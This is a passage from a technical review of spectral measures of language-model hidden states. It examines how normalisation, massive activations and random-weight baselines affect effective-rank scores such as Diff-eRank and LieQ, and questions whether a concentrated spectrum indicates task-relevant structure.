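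Rescaling every token to the same length is a more drastic step. It divides each row by its own length, so all tokens have equal energy and only their directions matter. The common length can be 1 or √d, since the spectral measures ignore overall scale. But rescaling discards length differences that might carry information.

There is an argument for rescaling in the architecture itself. In most current language models, each attention or feedforward block first normalises its input, usually by the formula

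√d · x / ‖x‖

where x is a token's hidden state and ‖x‖ its length. Learned weights for each coordinate follow, which one can count as part of the next matrix. A rescaled activation matrix is therefore close to what the next block receives. The raw matrix describes the residual stream itself.

Because of the same step, it matters where in the model a researcher measures. Queries, keys and values are projections of normalised hidden states, so an extreme length in the residual stream does not carry over into them. Xiao and colleagues measure these projections in LieQ, so an argument about extreme raw hidden states does not apply to their scores without further work. In the widely used Hugging Face software, the final entry in the list of hidden states comes after the model's last normalisation, while the earlier entries are raw, as Wang found by checking the code for Qwen3. A plot of effective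 rank against depth can therefore show a jump at the end that comes partly from the switch to normalised states.

### Massive activations

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations, the extreme entries in some tokens' hidden states, through Llama and Qwen models. It counts attention and feedforward parts as separate blocks, so Qwen3 8B has 72. Block 14 adds huge values to a few coordinates of a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values through the middle of the network, where blocks typically add amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller. Blocks 70 and 72 then cancel them by adding values of opposite sign.

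Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on its meaning. In Qwen3 8B, 99.93 per cent of vocabulary items develop them when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction, and an early feedforward block amplifies vectors roughly in proportion to the square of their alignment with that direction. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in the same way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

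After the amplification, the hidden states of the affected tokens point in almost the same direction, whatever words the tokens represent. In Llama 2 7B, their cosine similarities approach 1. The middle layers of such a model therefore contain a very long vector that depends little on the text.

### One long row bounds the whole spectrum

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single row of this kind forces the spectrum to concentrate. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let α measure how well the others align with the first:

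α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between token i and the first token, and the sum runs over the other tokens. Alpha is 0 if all of them are at right angles to the first token and 1 if all lie along its line. The theorem is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest sum of the tokens' squared coordinates along any one direction, so it is at least the sum along the first token's direction. Along that direction, the first token contributes M, and every other token contributes its squared norm times the squared cosine of its angle with the first. The other tokens' contributions add up to αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

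The total energy of the matrix is M + R. Dividing by it, and writing c for the ratio M/R, gives a lower bound on the top-1 energy fraction:

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

A bound on the entropy H of the energy shares follows. For a given top share, the entropy is greatest when the remaining energy spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions. This maximum falls as the top share rises beyond 1/r. As long as p is at least 1/r, one can therefore put p in place of the unknown p₁:

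H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

The exponential of the right-hand side is a ceiling on the energy effective rank.

If the first token in a matrix of rank 128 has 100 times the energy of all the others together (c = 100), and the others are orthogonal to it (α = 0), then p is 100/101, or 0.990. The three terms of the bound are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.048, which add up to 0.104, so the energy effective rank is at most 1.11. It is 1.11 if the other 127 tokens spread over 127 equally strong directions and 1.06 if they all lie on a single line, so their arrangement can change the effective rank by only about 0.05.

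The singular-value effective rank (RankMe), which gives weak directions more weight, is 26 and 1.36 for the same two arrangements. It still reflects the rest of the matrix, although it is also far below the 127 that the other tokens would have on their own.

The ceiling depends on the length of the passage, because M comes from one token and R grows with every token added. Suppose the first hidden state has 100 times the norm of each of the others and is again at right angles to them. In a passage of 128 tokens, the energy effective rank cannot exceed 1.14. The ceiling is 2.6 with 1,024 tokens, and about 20 with 4,096 tokens in a model with a hidden size of at least 4,096. The same layer would therefore look much less compressed on long documents than on short questions.

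The theorem covers one extreme row, but real passages may have several. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that n extreme tokens would still confine the energy to at most about n directions. If these tokens point in almost the same direction, as Sun and colleagues found, several would concentrate the spectrum about as much as one.

### Evidence from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested how far this mechanism explains real spectra. They computed the entropy and the first token's norm at every layer of six models, including Pythia 410M, LLaMA3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The entropy dropped at the same layers where the norm rose sharply. After standardising both curves, they found an average Pearson correlation of −0.9 between their layer-to-layer changes, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. In Pythia 410M, their theoretical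 upper bound on the entropy nearly equalled the measured value in the compressed layers but was loose in the early layers.

The correlation is less independent evidence than it looks. The authors compute the entropy from a matrix that includes the first token, so some relation is guaranteed once that token's norm is large. Correlating layer-to-layer changes also makes the result depend heavily on one or two abrupt jumps. In LLaMA3 8B, the first token has a very large norm in almost all layers, so the layer-to-layer changes are nearly flat, and the authors treat the coefficient as ill-defined. The close match with the ceiling is stronger evidence, because it shows that the first token accounts for nearly all of the concentration in those layers.

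The layer at which the drop occurs hardly depends on the input. In Pythia 410M it is always layer 5, and tests on code, web prose and harder mathematics gave similar curves. Gemma 7B reaches the same state in a different way. Its first token has a large norm from the start, and the norms of the other tokens shrink. The theorem depends on the ratio c, which rises whether the first token's norm grows or the other tokens' norms shrink.

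To test the cause directly, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated only what the feedforward part of the first layer in LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, instead of rising to about a hundred times as much, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Normally between 85 and 100 per cent of the heads in the affected layers direct a large share of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink, but no head did so in the ablated model. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared completely only when the researchers ablated every stage.

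The paper gives the entropy in bits but labels the curves "normalized entropy", so it is hard to tell how much the matrix spread out. If the figures are in bits, the energy effective rank rose from 1.01 to between 1.3 and 1.4, and one direction still dominated the ablated layers. If they are fractions of the maximum possible entropy, the effective rank of a matrix of rank 128 would rise from 1.1 to between 7 and 11. The effective rank rises either way, but only the larger increase would justify saying that the layer is no longer compressed.

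### An audit of an unmodified model

Wang measured how these choices affect the results for a single published model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional hidden states. Wang did this before the fine-tuning experiments that are the paper's main subject, so the model was unaltered. Wang computed the measures at layer 14 and at the last layer, first with the hidden states as the software returns them and then after scaling every token's vector to the same length. Wang centred the data for the top-1 energy and the energy effective rank.

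| Layer and rows | Top-1 energy | Energy effective rank | RankMe, not centred | RankMe, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, as returned | 0.995 | 1.06 | 120 | 121 |
| 14, rescaled | 0.058 | 309 | 718 | 782 |
| Last, as returned | 0.134 | 193 | 771 | 823 |
| Last, rescaled | 0.131 | 192 | 765 | 818 |

At layer 14, one direction holds 99.5 per cent of the variance. If each passage of about 120 tokens contained one extreme token, its hidden state would need to be only about 150 times as long as the others to produce that share. The energy effective rank at this layer is 1.06, practically its minimum, even though the model is healthy. Wang concludes that the measure cannot detect collapse at such a layer, because it can hardly fall any further. Rescaling raises the effective rank to 309.

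Wang adds that RankMe does not have this problem and "retains usable range". This is partly true, but RankMe's value of 120 is only a sixth of the 718 it gives after rescaling, so the extreme tokens severely lower it too. Centring made almost no difference at layer 14, as expected when the dominant direction comes from a small minority of rows. Rescaling made almost no difference at the last layer, where the software has already normalised the hidden states.

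Rescaling the rows reverses which layer has the more concentrated spectrum, as measured by energy effective rank, where lower values mean more concentration. Layer 14 scores 1.06 against the last layer's 193 when the rows are raw, and 309 against 192 when they are rescaled. RankMe is lower for layer 14 in both cases, but rescaling narrows the gap from more than sixfold to about 6 per cent. A researcher who takes a concentrated spectrum as a sign of structure could therefore pick either layer as the more structured, depending on whether the rows are rescaled. The audit covers only one small model and two of its layers.

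### Whether the compression has a function

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the concentration reflects how a language model processes its input. In their account, the model mixes information among tokens in its first layers, compresses it in the middle layers and refines it for prediction near the end. Massive activations mark the middle phase. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so heads that attend to it are effectively switched off and barely change the other tokens. They believe that this prevents excessive mixing, which would make all tokens alike, and that a few dominant directions preserve the broad context while the model discards redundancy. They also note that classifiers trained on hidden states do best in the middle layers.

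The ablation shows that massive activations cause both the very low entropy and the attention sinks in LLaMA3 8B, since removing one contribution to one token eliminated both. It does not show that the other tokens' hidden states had become simpler. A layer would also score near 1 if its ordinary tokens were as varied as ever but one very long row outweighed them. The outcomes reported for the ablated model are entropy, attention sinks and token norms, none of which measures how well it predicts text or performs a task. The intervention also changes attention in every later layer, so the ordinary tokens' hidden states differ between the ablated and intact models. Dropping the first row from the matrix without changing the network would be a cleaner test of whether the other tokens are compressed.

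Measurements that give the first token less weight do not show a deep valley. After rescaling, layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B has a higher energy effective rank than the last layer. Chun and colleagues built their matrix for Llama3 from only the last tokens of sentences, and its participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and then fell. They compare sentences with one another, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compare tokens within a prompt, so both curves can be right. But a raw single-prompt spectrum does not show that everything in the middle of the network is compressed.

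Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that models don't need massive activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied the normalisation. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1 with activations as large as 3,818. Adding a second normalisation at the end of each block cut the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8, and another variant cut it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Switching off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than tripled the largest activation to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity to 10.4. Attention sinks were about as common in the models with small activations as in the original. If the useful function is to let heads switch off, a model can apparently have it without the giant vector that lowers the raw effective rank.

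## Comparing trained weights with untrained ones

Even with the tokens, their preparation and the formula fixed, an effective rank of 50 is hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison. It could reflect what the network learned, its architecture or the kind of text it received. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) measured the energy effective rank of Qwen3-0.6B, leaving out the first token and averaging over all 28 layers. It was about 165 for Wikipedia text and about 50 for time series converted into tokens. With random weights, the same network scored about 440 on the time series, which shows that training lowered the value.

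Other measurements of hidden states need the same check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features meant to be interpretable. In many settings, the standard quality scores were similar whether the underlying transformer was trained or random. They recommend routinely comparing results with random baselines.

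Diff-eRank and LieQ both subtract an untrained baseline from a spectral measure. Diff-eRank randomises the whole network to get its baseline, while LieQ randomises one matrix and keeps the trained hidden states that enter it.

### An untrained copy of the whole model

Wei and colleagues proposed Diff-eRank in 2024 as a score for complete language models. They pass the same text through an untrained and a trained copy of a model and collect the hidden states just before the final output step. In each copy, they subtract the mean vector z̄ from every token's vector zᵢ and scale the result to length 1:

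uᵢ = (zᵢ − z̄) / ‖zᵢ − z̄‖

Averaging the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ over all tokens gives a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1. These eigenvalues are the energy shares of the centred and rescaled activation matrix. Wei and colleagues apply Roy and Vetterli's formula to the covariance matrix, so in effect they compute the energy effective rank of the hidden states. The score for one text is

Diff-eRank = effective rank (untrained) − effective rank (trained)

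A positive score means that the trained model's hidden states are more concentrated than the untrained model's. The score for a dataset is computed by averaging each model's entropies over all texts, taking the exponential of each average, and then taking the difference.

The experiments measured Diff-eRank on five OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. On Dolly-15k, a collection of human-written instructions, Diff-eRank rose with every increase in model size, from 54.35 to 89.81. It also rose at every step on Wikipedia, web text and conversations. The experiments then compared Diff-eRank with accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), computing it on the text of each question and its correct answer. "Reduced loss" is the fall in average negative log-probability per token from the untrained to the trained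 model.

| OPT model | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA reduced loss | OpenBookQA Diff-eRank | PIQA accuracy | PIQA reduced loss | PIQA Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.276 | 5.734 | 1.410 | 0.619 | 6.472 | 4.647 |
| 1.3B | 0.332 | 6.138 | 2.140 | 0.714 | 6.928 | 6.294 |
| 2.7B | 0.370 | 6.204 | 2.338 | 0.733 | 6.999 | 6.774 |
| 6.7B | 0.360 | 6.258 | 2.280 | 0.756 | 7.077 | 6.950 |
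| 13B | 0.366 | 6.236 | 3.032 | 0.767 | 7.068 | 7.267 |

Diff-eRank ranks the models in nearly the same order as accuracy does. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy is 0.9 on OpenBookQA and 1 on PIQA, compared with 0.6 and 0.9 for reduced loss. However, there are only five models, and ranking them by parameter count alone would give 0.7 and 1, so almost any measure that grows with model size would do well on this test.

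The scale of the score depends heavily on the text. The 13B model scores 3 on OpenBookQA and 263 on web text, mainly because OpenBookQA questions are short. After centring, N tokens span at most N − 1 directions, so two effective ranks can differ by at most N − 2. The averaging method also affects the score. When Wei and colleagues averaged the effective ranks instead of the entropies, the scores on Dolly-15k ranged from 66.81 to 131.42 but still rose with model size. The number of texts made little difference, as the 1.3B model scored between 132 and 136 with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 Wikipedia passages.

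Diff-eRank scores from different model families are not comparable. On Dolly-15k, the smallest OpenELM model, with 270 million parameters, has a Diff-eRank of 114.76 and an average accuracy of 0.618 on the PIQA and WinoGrande benchmarks. Cerebras-GPT 13B has a lower Diff-eRank, 77.78, but a higher accuracy, 0.706. Within the OpenELM family, accuracy rises by ten percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, while Diff-eRank rises by only 4 per cent.

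### The test on separate layers

The most relevant results for comparing layers are Wei and colleagues' Diff-eRank values for the first, middle and last layers of the OPT models, again computed on Dolly-15k.

| Layer | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.07 | 73.03 | 66.93 | 49.24 | 41.83 |
| Middle | 87.75 | 51.98 | 56.16 | 66.63 | 73.88 |
| Last | 54.35 | 76.39 | 83.02 | 89.60 | 89.81 |

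The score trends upward with model size only in the last layer. In the first layer, it falls by more than 40 per cent as the models grow. In the middle layer, it drops sharply between the two smallest models and then climbs, but the 13B model still scores lower than the 125M model.

The ranking of the layers by score also changes. In the 125M model, the middle layer scores highest and the last layer lowest, while in the 13B model the last layer scores highest and the first layer lowest.

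Wei and colleagues conclude that Diff-eRank should be measured at the last layer, because that layer integrates the processing of the whole network. This is a reasonable defence of Diff-eRank as a score for models, but it does not support using the same difference to compare layers. The table gives some evidence against doing so. If a larger reduction meant a better layer, the first layer of the strongest model would be worse than the first layer of the weakest. A good first layer may have a different function, perhaps keeping words apart so that later layers can combine them. In that case, the same score means different things at different depths, and ranking layers by it requires a further argument about what each layer should do. Xiao and colleagues cite Diff-eRank as the inspiration for LieQ, which ranks every layer of a model by a related difference.

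### What a wholly random network controls for

An untrained copy has the same width, depth and vocabulary as the trained model and receives the same tokens. Subtracting the copy's effective rank from the trained model's therefore removes some of the effect of a short or repetitive text. When a passage repeats a word many times, both models have fewer distinct vectors.

The subtraction does not fully correct for width. For N rows of independent noise in d dimensions, with N no larger than d, the energy effective rank is about

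N · exp(−N / 2d)

OPT 125M has 768-dimensional hidden states and OPT 13B has 5,120. For a 200-token passage, the formula gives about 176 for the smaller width and 196 for the larger. If untrained hidden states behaved like such noise and training brought both models to the same effective rank, the larger model would still score 20 points higher. The actual rise on Dolly-15k was 35. Wei and colleagues' tables for OPT list only the difference, so readers cannot tell how much of the trend comes from the trained models rather than the baseline. Width cannot explain the falling scores in the first layer, though, since greater width would raise them.

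The baseline for reduced loss varies much less. An untrained model of any width gives roughly equal probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, so its loss is always close to log 50,000, or 10.8. Subtracting a constant does not change how the models rank.

The untrained copy also depends on how its weights are initialised. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) tracks the expected inner products between token vectors through randomly initialised layers to measure how quickly the vectors become similar. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that token vectors can become nearly identical after 12 layers, but that dropout, which switches off random entries, or very small initial weights can prevent this. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) reports that in randomly initialised transformers, one singular value of the matrix of token vectors usually dominates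 the others.

That seems to conflict with the value of 440 that Roger and colleagues found for a random network. Centring may explain the difference, because it removes any component that all tokens share. Roger and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both centred their data, so near-identical token vectors need not give a low effective rank in either case. Without centring, the effective rank could be close to 1 before training, which would leave almost no room for it to fall.

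The difference between trained and untrained scores includes every effect of training, even those that have little to do with "noise reduction". Massive activations, for example, appear in trained networks but not in the untrained copy, so the subtraction does not remove their effect. Scaling each row to length 1 does not always help, because Wei and colleagues subtract the mean first. If one token in a 100-token passage is 1,000 times as long as the others, the mean is about ten ordinary lengths long. Subtracting it leaves every ordinary token pointing in nearly the same direction, with about 99 per cent of its energy along a single line. Diff-eRank would then show a very large reduction. Trained models usually cancel massive activations before the final output, so the problem is more likely to affect the middle layers than the last one.

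A larger fall in effective rank from the untrained value also doesn't guarantee a better model. Roger and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, once from random weights and once from the weights of the trained language model. The effective rank fell from 440 to about 10 within 500 steps when training started from random weights, and gradually from 50 to about 27 when it started from the language model. The network that started from the language model learned faster and reached lower forecasting errors, with the largest advantage early in training, even though its effective rank stayed closer to the untrained value. Wei and colleagues define Diff-eRank for models with a compute-optimal amount of training, so this does not contradict their results, but it limits how far one can extend the idea.

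### One random matrix at a time

LieQ uses a narrower baseline. Xiao and colleagues run a text through the trained model and keep the hidden states H that enter a layer, one row per token. They multiply H by one of the layer's trained projections, W, to get a matrix of outputs:

Z = HWᵀ

They then draw a random matrix W̃ from the distribution used to initialise the layer's weights, and apply it to the same trained hidden states:

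Z̃ = HW̃ᵀ

A singular value decomposition of each output gives its compactness C, which is an effective rank, and its top-k energy fraction E_k. Two differences compare the trained projection with the random one:

relative drop in compactness = (C(Z̃) − C(Z)) / C(Z̃)

gain in top-k energy = E_k(Z) − E_k(Z̃)

Both differences are positive when the trained output is more concentrated than the random one. For example, if the effective rank is 40 under the random matrix and 30 under the trained one, the relative drop is 0.25. In the 2026 version, Xiao and colleagues average the relative drop over attention heads and types of projection to get one score per layer. In the 2025 version, they used only queries, keys and values, and computed the two differences on a single representative passage from each of two length ranges, 33 to 128 and 129 to 512 tokens.

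Dividing by C(Z̃) isolates only the changes due to training W, although Xiao and colleagues say that it isolates the changes due to training. The embeddings and all the earlier layers are trained in both terms of the comparison, so both terms include their effects on the hidden states.

### What the random projection preserves

The following argument about how much of the hidden states' structure cancels is derived from the definitions and is not a published result about LieQ. The energies of H are the non-zero eigenvalues of HHᵀ, the table of inner products between its rows, which represent tokens. Two matrices with the same table therefore have the same spectrum, and multiplying the table by a constant leaves every energy share unchanged.

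Let the entries of W̃ be independent, with mean 0 and variance s², and let the projection have m outputs. Each output for token i is a weighted sum of the entries of its hidden state, hᵢ. Multiplying the same output for tokens i and j gives a sum of terms

w_a w_b hᵢₐ hⱼ_b

Where a and b differ, the two weights are independent and the term averages to zero. Where they are equal, the term averages to s² hᵢₐ hⱼₐ. Adding these up over all entries and all m outputs gives

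average of z̃ᵢ · z̃ⱼ = m s² (hᵢ · hⱼ)

so on average the random projection only multiplies the table of inner products by a constant. *Exploiting Low-Dimensional Manifold of Features for Few-Shot Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) derives the same identity, with a variance of 1/(3d), in a study of microscope images.

A single random matrix preserves the table only approximately. *Dimensionality Reduction of Affine Variational Inequalities Using Random Projections* (2014) gives a bound on the error. For 128 outputs, a common size for an attention head, the error in an inner product is less than half the product of the two vectors' lengths with a probability of at least 98 per cent. This bound is loose, since the typical error for two orthogonal vectors is about 1/√128, or 9 per cent, of that product.

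Even small errors in the inner products add up across the spectrum. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) treats recording a limited number of neurons as a random projection of the full population. A random matrix then stands between two copies of the square root of the true spectrum, so the observed eigenvalues generally differ from the true ones. The law of Chun and colleagues for finite samples gives the size of the effect on the participation ratio. If γ is the participation ratio of the hidden states for the chosen tokens, then after a random projection to m outputs

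1 / (participation ratio) ≈ 1/m + 1/γ

This assumes that the tokens' vectors have similar lengths, as they do after the usual normalisation. With 128 outputs, hidden states with a participation ratio of 10 would give an output ratio of about 9.3, and hidden states with a ratio of 100 would give about 56. The random baseline therefore barely changes the ratio when the spectrum is concentrated, but lowers it substantially when the spectrum is spread out, because the number of outputs limits it.

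With the trained projection, the inner products become

zᵢ · zⱼ = hᵢᵀ (WᵀW) hⱼ

and the random baseline replaces WᵀW, on average, by a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity treats all input directions alike. LieQ's difference thus measures whether the trained projection amplifies the directions in which the hidden states already have most energy, or the weaker ones. It does not measure how structured those hidden states are.

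In the extreme case where all the hidden states lie along one line, both outputs have an effective rank of 1 (unless the trained projection removes that line altogether), so the relative drop is zero even though the layer's input is as concentrated as it can be. At the other extreme, where the hidden states are pure noise spread evenly over all directions, a projection that amplifies only a few directions will get a large positive score and look structured, even though its input contains no information.

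The formula also limits how high a layer can score. Because an effective rank cannot be less than 1, the relative drop is at most 1 − 1/C(Z̃). A layer whose random baseline has an effective rank of 50 can reach 0.98, while a layer with a baseline of 1.5 can reach only 0.33. Xiao and colleagues divide by the baseline to make layers comparable, but this limit means the scores are still not fully comparable. They also describe the selection as "relying only on the intrinsic weight statistics", but two layers with identical weights could have different scores if their hidden states had different spectra.

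### A projection that suppresses the dominant direction

Suppose ten tokens, five nouns and five verbs, have two-dimensional hidden states, with the nouns at (3, 1) and the verbs at (3, −1). The first coordinate is the same for every token, so it cannot distinguish them, but it holds 90 of the 100 units of energy. The second coordinate holds the other 10 and separates nouns from verbs perfectly. LieQ's formulas do not subtract the mean, so they include all of the first coordinate's energy.

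A random projection with many outputs keeps the ratio of 90 to 10. If a trained projection shrinks the shared coordinate to a third of its size and leaves the other alone, the tokens move to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each direction holds 10 units. The table compares this with other things a trained projection might do.

| Projection | Shared energy | Noun–verb energy | Top-1 energy | Energy effective rank | Relative drop | Top-1 gain |
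|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on average | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.38 | – | – |
| Shrinks shared coordinate to a third | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| Shrinks it to a ninth | 1.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes it | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Removes noun–verb coordinate | 90 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Shrinking the shared coordinate to a third makes the useful noun–verb distinction more prominent, but the projection scores as less concentrated than random. Shrinking the coordinate to a ninth makes the noun–verb direction dominant, but the score is zero because the two directions have exchanged their shares. The last two rows have the same positive score, although one projection keeps only the noun–verb distinction and the other destroys it.

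A trained model might well suppress a coordinate like this one. If the outputs are keys, a component that all keys share adds the same amount to every token's score for a given query in the original attention formula. Softmax cancels equal additions, so the shared component doesn't affect where the head attends.

Something similar may be happening in real models. In Xiao and colleagues' 2026 plots, the gain in top-k energy appears to be negative at nearly every layer of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, falling as low as about −0.6. Only the 0.6B model seems to have both positive and negative gains. If so, trained projections usually spread energy more evenly than random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training concentrates information. The plots leave it unclear whether compactness follows the same pattern. Its plotted values are 50 to 200, but a relative drop cannot exceed 1,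 so the plots must show something else, perhaps a difference between effective ranks.

The 2025 scoring rule mishandles negative values. It takes the absolute value of the relative drop, so a projection that is less concentrated than random gets a higher score when the difference is larger. That version uses unsquared singular values, and with these the projection that shrinks the shared coordinate to a third has a relative drop of −0.14, which the rule counts as +0.14.

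The rule divides each layer's signed top-k gain by the largest gain in any layer. If every gain is negative, the largest is the one closest to zero, and dividing by it reverses the order. For example, if the best layer has a gain of −0.1, it would score 1, while a layer with a gain of −0.5 would score 5. As written, the formula would then favour the layer whose trained projection concentrates energy least. The 2026 version avoids both problems by selecting layers by the signed relative drop alone.

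## The inference from a concentrated spectrum to task-relevant structure

Even if a researcher has chosen the tokens sensibly, used a clear formula and subtracted a fair baseline, a concentrated spectrum still has to be interpreted. Wei and colleagues write that "a lower rank indicates that the information has been structured or compressed". Xiao and colleagues go further and expect training to improve a layer by "organizing information into task-relevant structures while eliminating noise and redundancy". In their 2025 preprint, they treat a gain in top-k energy as further evidence of this. They dropped that remark from the 2026 version, but they still present the idea of task-relevant structures as the "core insight" behind compactness.

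Neither group sets out the reasoning in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. Training removes redundant information from the hidden states.
2. Removing redundancy concentrates the spectrum.
3. What remains is what the task needs.
4. So a larger share of energy in a few directions signals task-relevant structure.

The inference runs from effect to cause, so even if all three premises are true, a concentrated spectrum is good evidence of task-relevant structure only if few other things produce one. But massive activations and components shared by all tokens also produce concentrated spectra. The premises themselves have problems too.

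### What training removes

The first premise is false as a claim about what the hidden states contain. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely have different last-token hidden states in a standard language model, both before and after training. The hidden state is a smooth (more exactly, real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so for any two prompts, the weights that give both the same hidden state are either all possible weights or a set of zero volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing in a set of zero volume, and gradient descent cannot move the weights into one.

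Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons between prompts in six language models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact text from one layer's hidden states by testing vocabulary items at each position in turn.

Information may remain in the hidden states but be hard to extract. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the hidden states determine a single correct input, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. When Wei and colleagues write that a model discards redundant information, they may mean only that this information becomes harder to extract or takes up less of the variance. On this weaker and more plausible reading, a low effective rank does not show that anything is missing. For example, any finite number of prompts can have distinct hidden states that all lie on a single line, where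 the effective rank is 1.

Evidence for the weaker claim is mixed. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to encode the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B as strings of zeros and ones, then approximately reconstruct the hidden states from those strings. They used the entropy of the strings to estimate the information in the hidden states. On artificial data built from r independent yes-or-no choices, the estimate was close to the correct value of r bits. On 262,144 passages of ordinary text, the estimate rose with depth, so the later layers did not appear to remove information.

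The estimate fell in one case, when Cho and colleagues gave the model worked examples followed by film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. Adding examples made the prompts longer and the model more accurate, yet the entropy at the final token went down. They conclude that the examples suppress information that is useless for the task. The argument depends on this kind of removal, but here it happens within a prompt in an already trained model, so it does not show what training does. The small networks also minimise reconstruction error, which depends mostly on high-variance directions, so a distinction that seems to have disappeared may only have become small.

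### Repetition and noise

In information theory, redundancy usually means repetition, and removing repetition makes a spectrum more even. If two coordinates with variance 1 hold the same signal, all their energy lies along one diagonal and the top-1 energy is 1. Replacing one copy with an independent signal of the same variance lowers the top-1 energy to 0.5. In this sense, a concentrated spectrum is redundant. Xiao and colleagues call an even spectrum redundant, so by redundancy they presumably mean variation that the task does not need.

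Removing unneeded variation concentrates the spectrum only if that variation was spread thinly across many directions. If a useful signal has energy 10 in one direction and noise has energy 0.1 in each of 100 others, the top-1 energy is 0.5, and removing the noise raises it to 1. But if the 100 weak directions are the useful ones, removing the strong direction lowers the top-1 energy from 0.5 to 0.01. Massive activations are an example of strong variation confined to a few directions.

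### Three meanings of "information"

The third premise, that what remains is what the task needs, depends on the meaning of "information". It could mean what a probe can decode from a layer, what the later layers use, or how many directions are needed to describe the data.

The information a probe can decode from a hidden state may differ from the information the model uses. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. After 1,000 training steps, less than 1 per cent of its training, Pythia-1B scores "is" higher than "are" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix from the end of training to the same hidden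 state, "are" scored higher. Linear probes could also detect whether the subject was singular or plural from the hidden states of the 1B and 6.9B models before the models' outputs reflected it.

To test whether the unembedding matrix caused such gaps, they trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in that matrix's learning rate. Raising the rate closed the gap between probe and output sooner and had little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

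Two models can have identical early hidden states but different unembedding matrices, so that one predicts the right verb and the other the wrong one. The spectrum of those hidden states is the same in both models, so it cannot show what either model uses to make its prediction.

Spectral entropy measures only how few directions describe the data, so it cannot show what is decodable from them. Suppose a probe predicts a label perfectly from a large set of hidden states. If the labels are then shuffled randomly among the tokens, a new probe will do no better than chance on held-out tokens, but every singular value will stay the same because the hidden states have not changed.

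Wei and colleagues interpret their entropy in information-theoretic terms. If each token's centred and rescaled vector were the state of a quantum system, the entropy of the covariance matrix would be the average number of qubits needed to encode a state. The theorem is sound for quantum states, but the entropy does not measure how much information hidden states carry about a text. No measurement can reliably distinguish two quantum states unless they are at right angles, so nearly parallel states count as almost the same. Hidden states, however, are ordinary lists of numbers, and a later layer can distinguish nearly parallel ones by amplifying the difference between them.

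### Changing the scale of a coordinate

In the earlier example of nouns and verbs, the dominant coordinate was the same for every token, so centring would remove it. Centring does not remove an irrelevant coordinate that varies across tokens. Suppose this coordinate equals 3 or −3, with variance 9, and an independent second coordinate gives the label, 1 for plural and −1 for singular, with variance 1. The top-1 energy is 0.9, but the top direction contains no information about the label. A researcher who took the concentration as a sign of task-relevant structure would be wrong, because it comes from the irrelevant coordinate.

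Multiplying the label coordinate by 3 lowers the top-1 energy to 0.5, but the label is exactly as decodable as before, since a positive value still means plural. The next layer can also divide its weight for that coordinate by 3 and get the same result.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) argues that a hidden layer is "only meaningful relative to what reads it", and that the share of structure measured there may differ from the share after the unembedding matrix. Rescaling can also change measurements on real models. In Pythia 1.4B, rescaling each coordinate lowered the share of structure due to part of speech at the deepest layer from 0.124 in the raw hidden states to 0.086. In a 125-million-parameter BabyLM model, it lowered the share only from 0.074 to 0.072.

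### Noise and channel capacity

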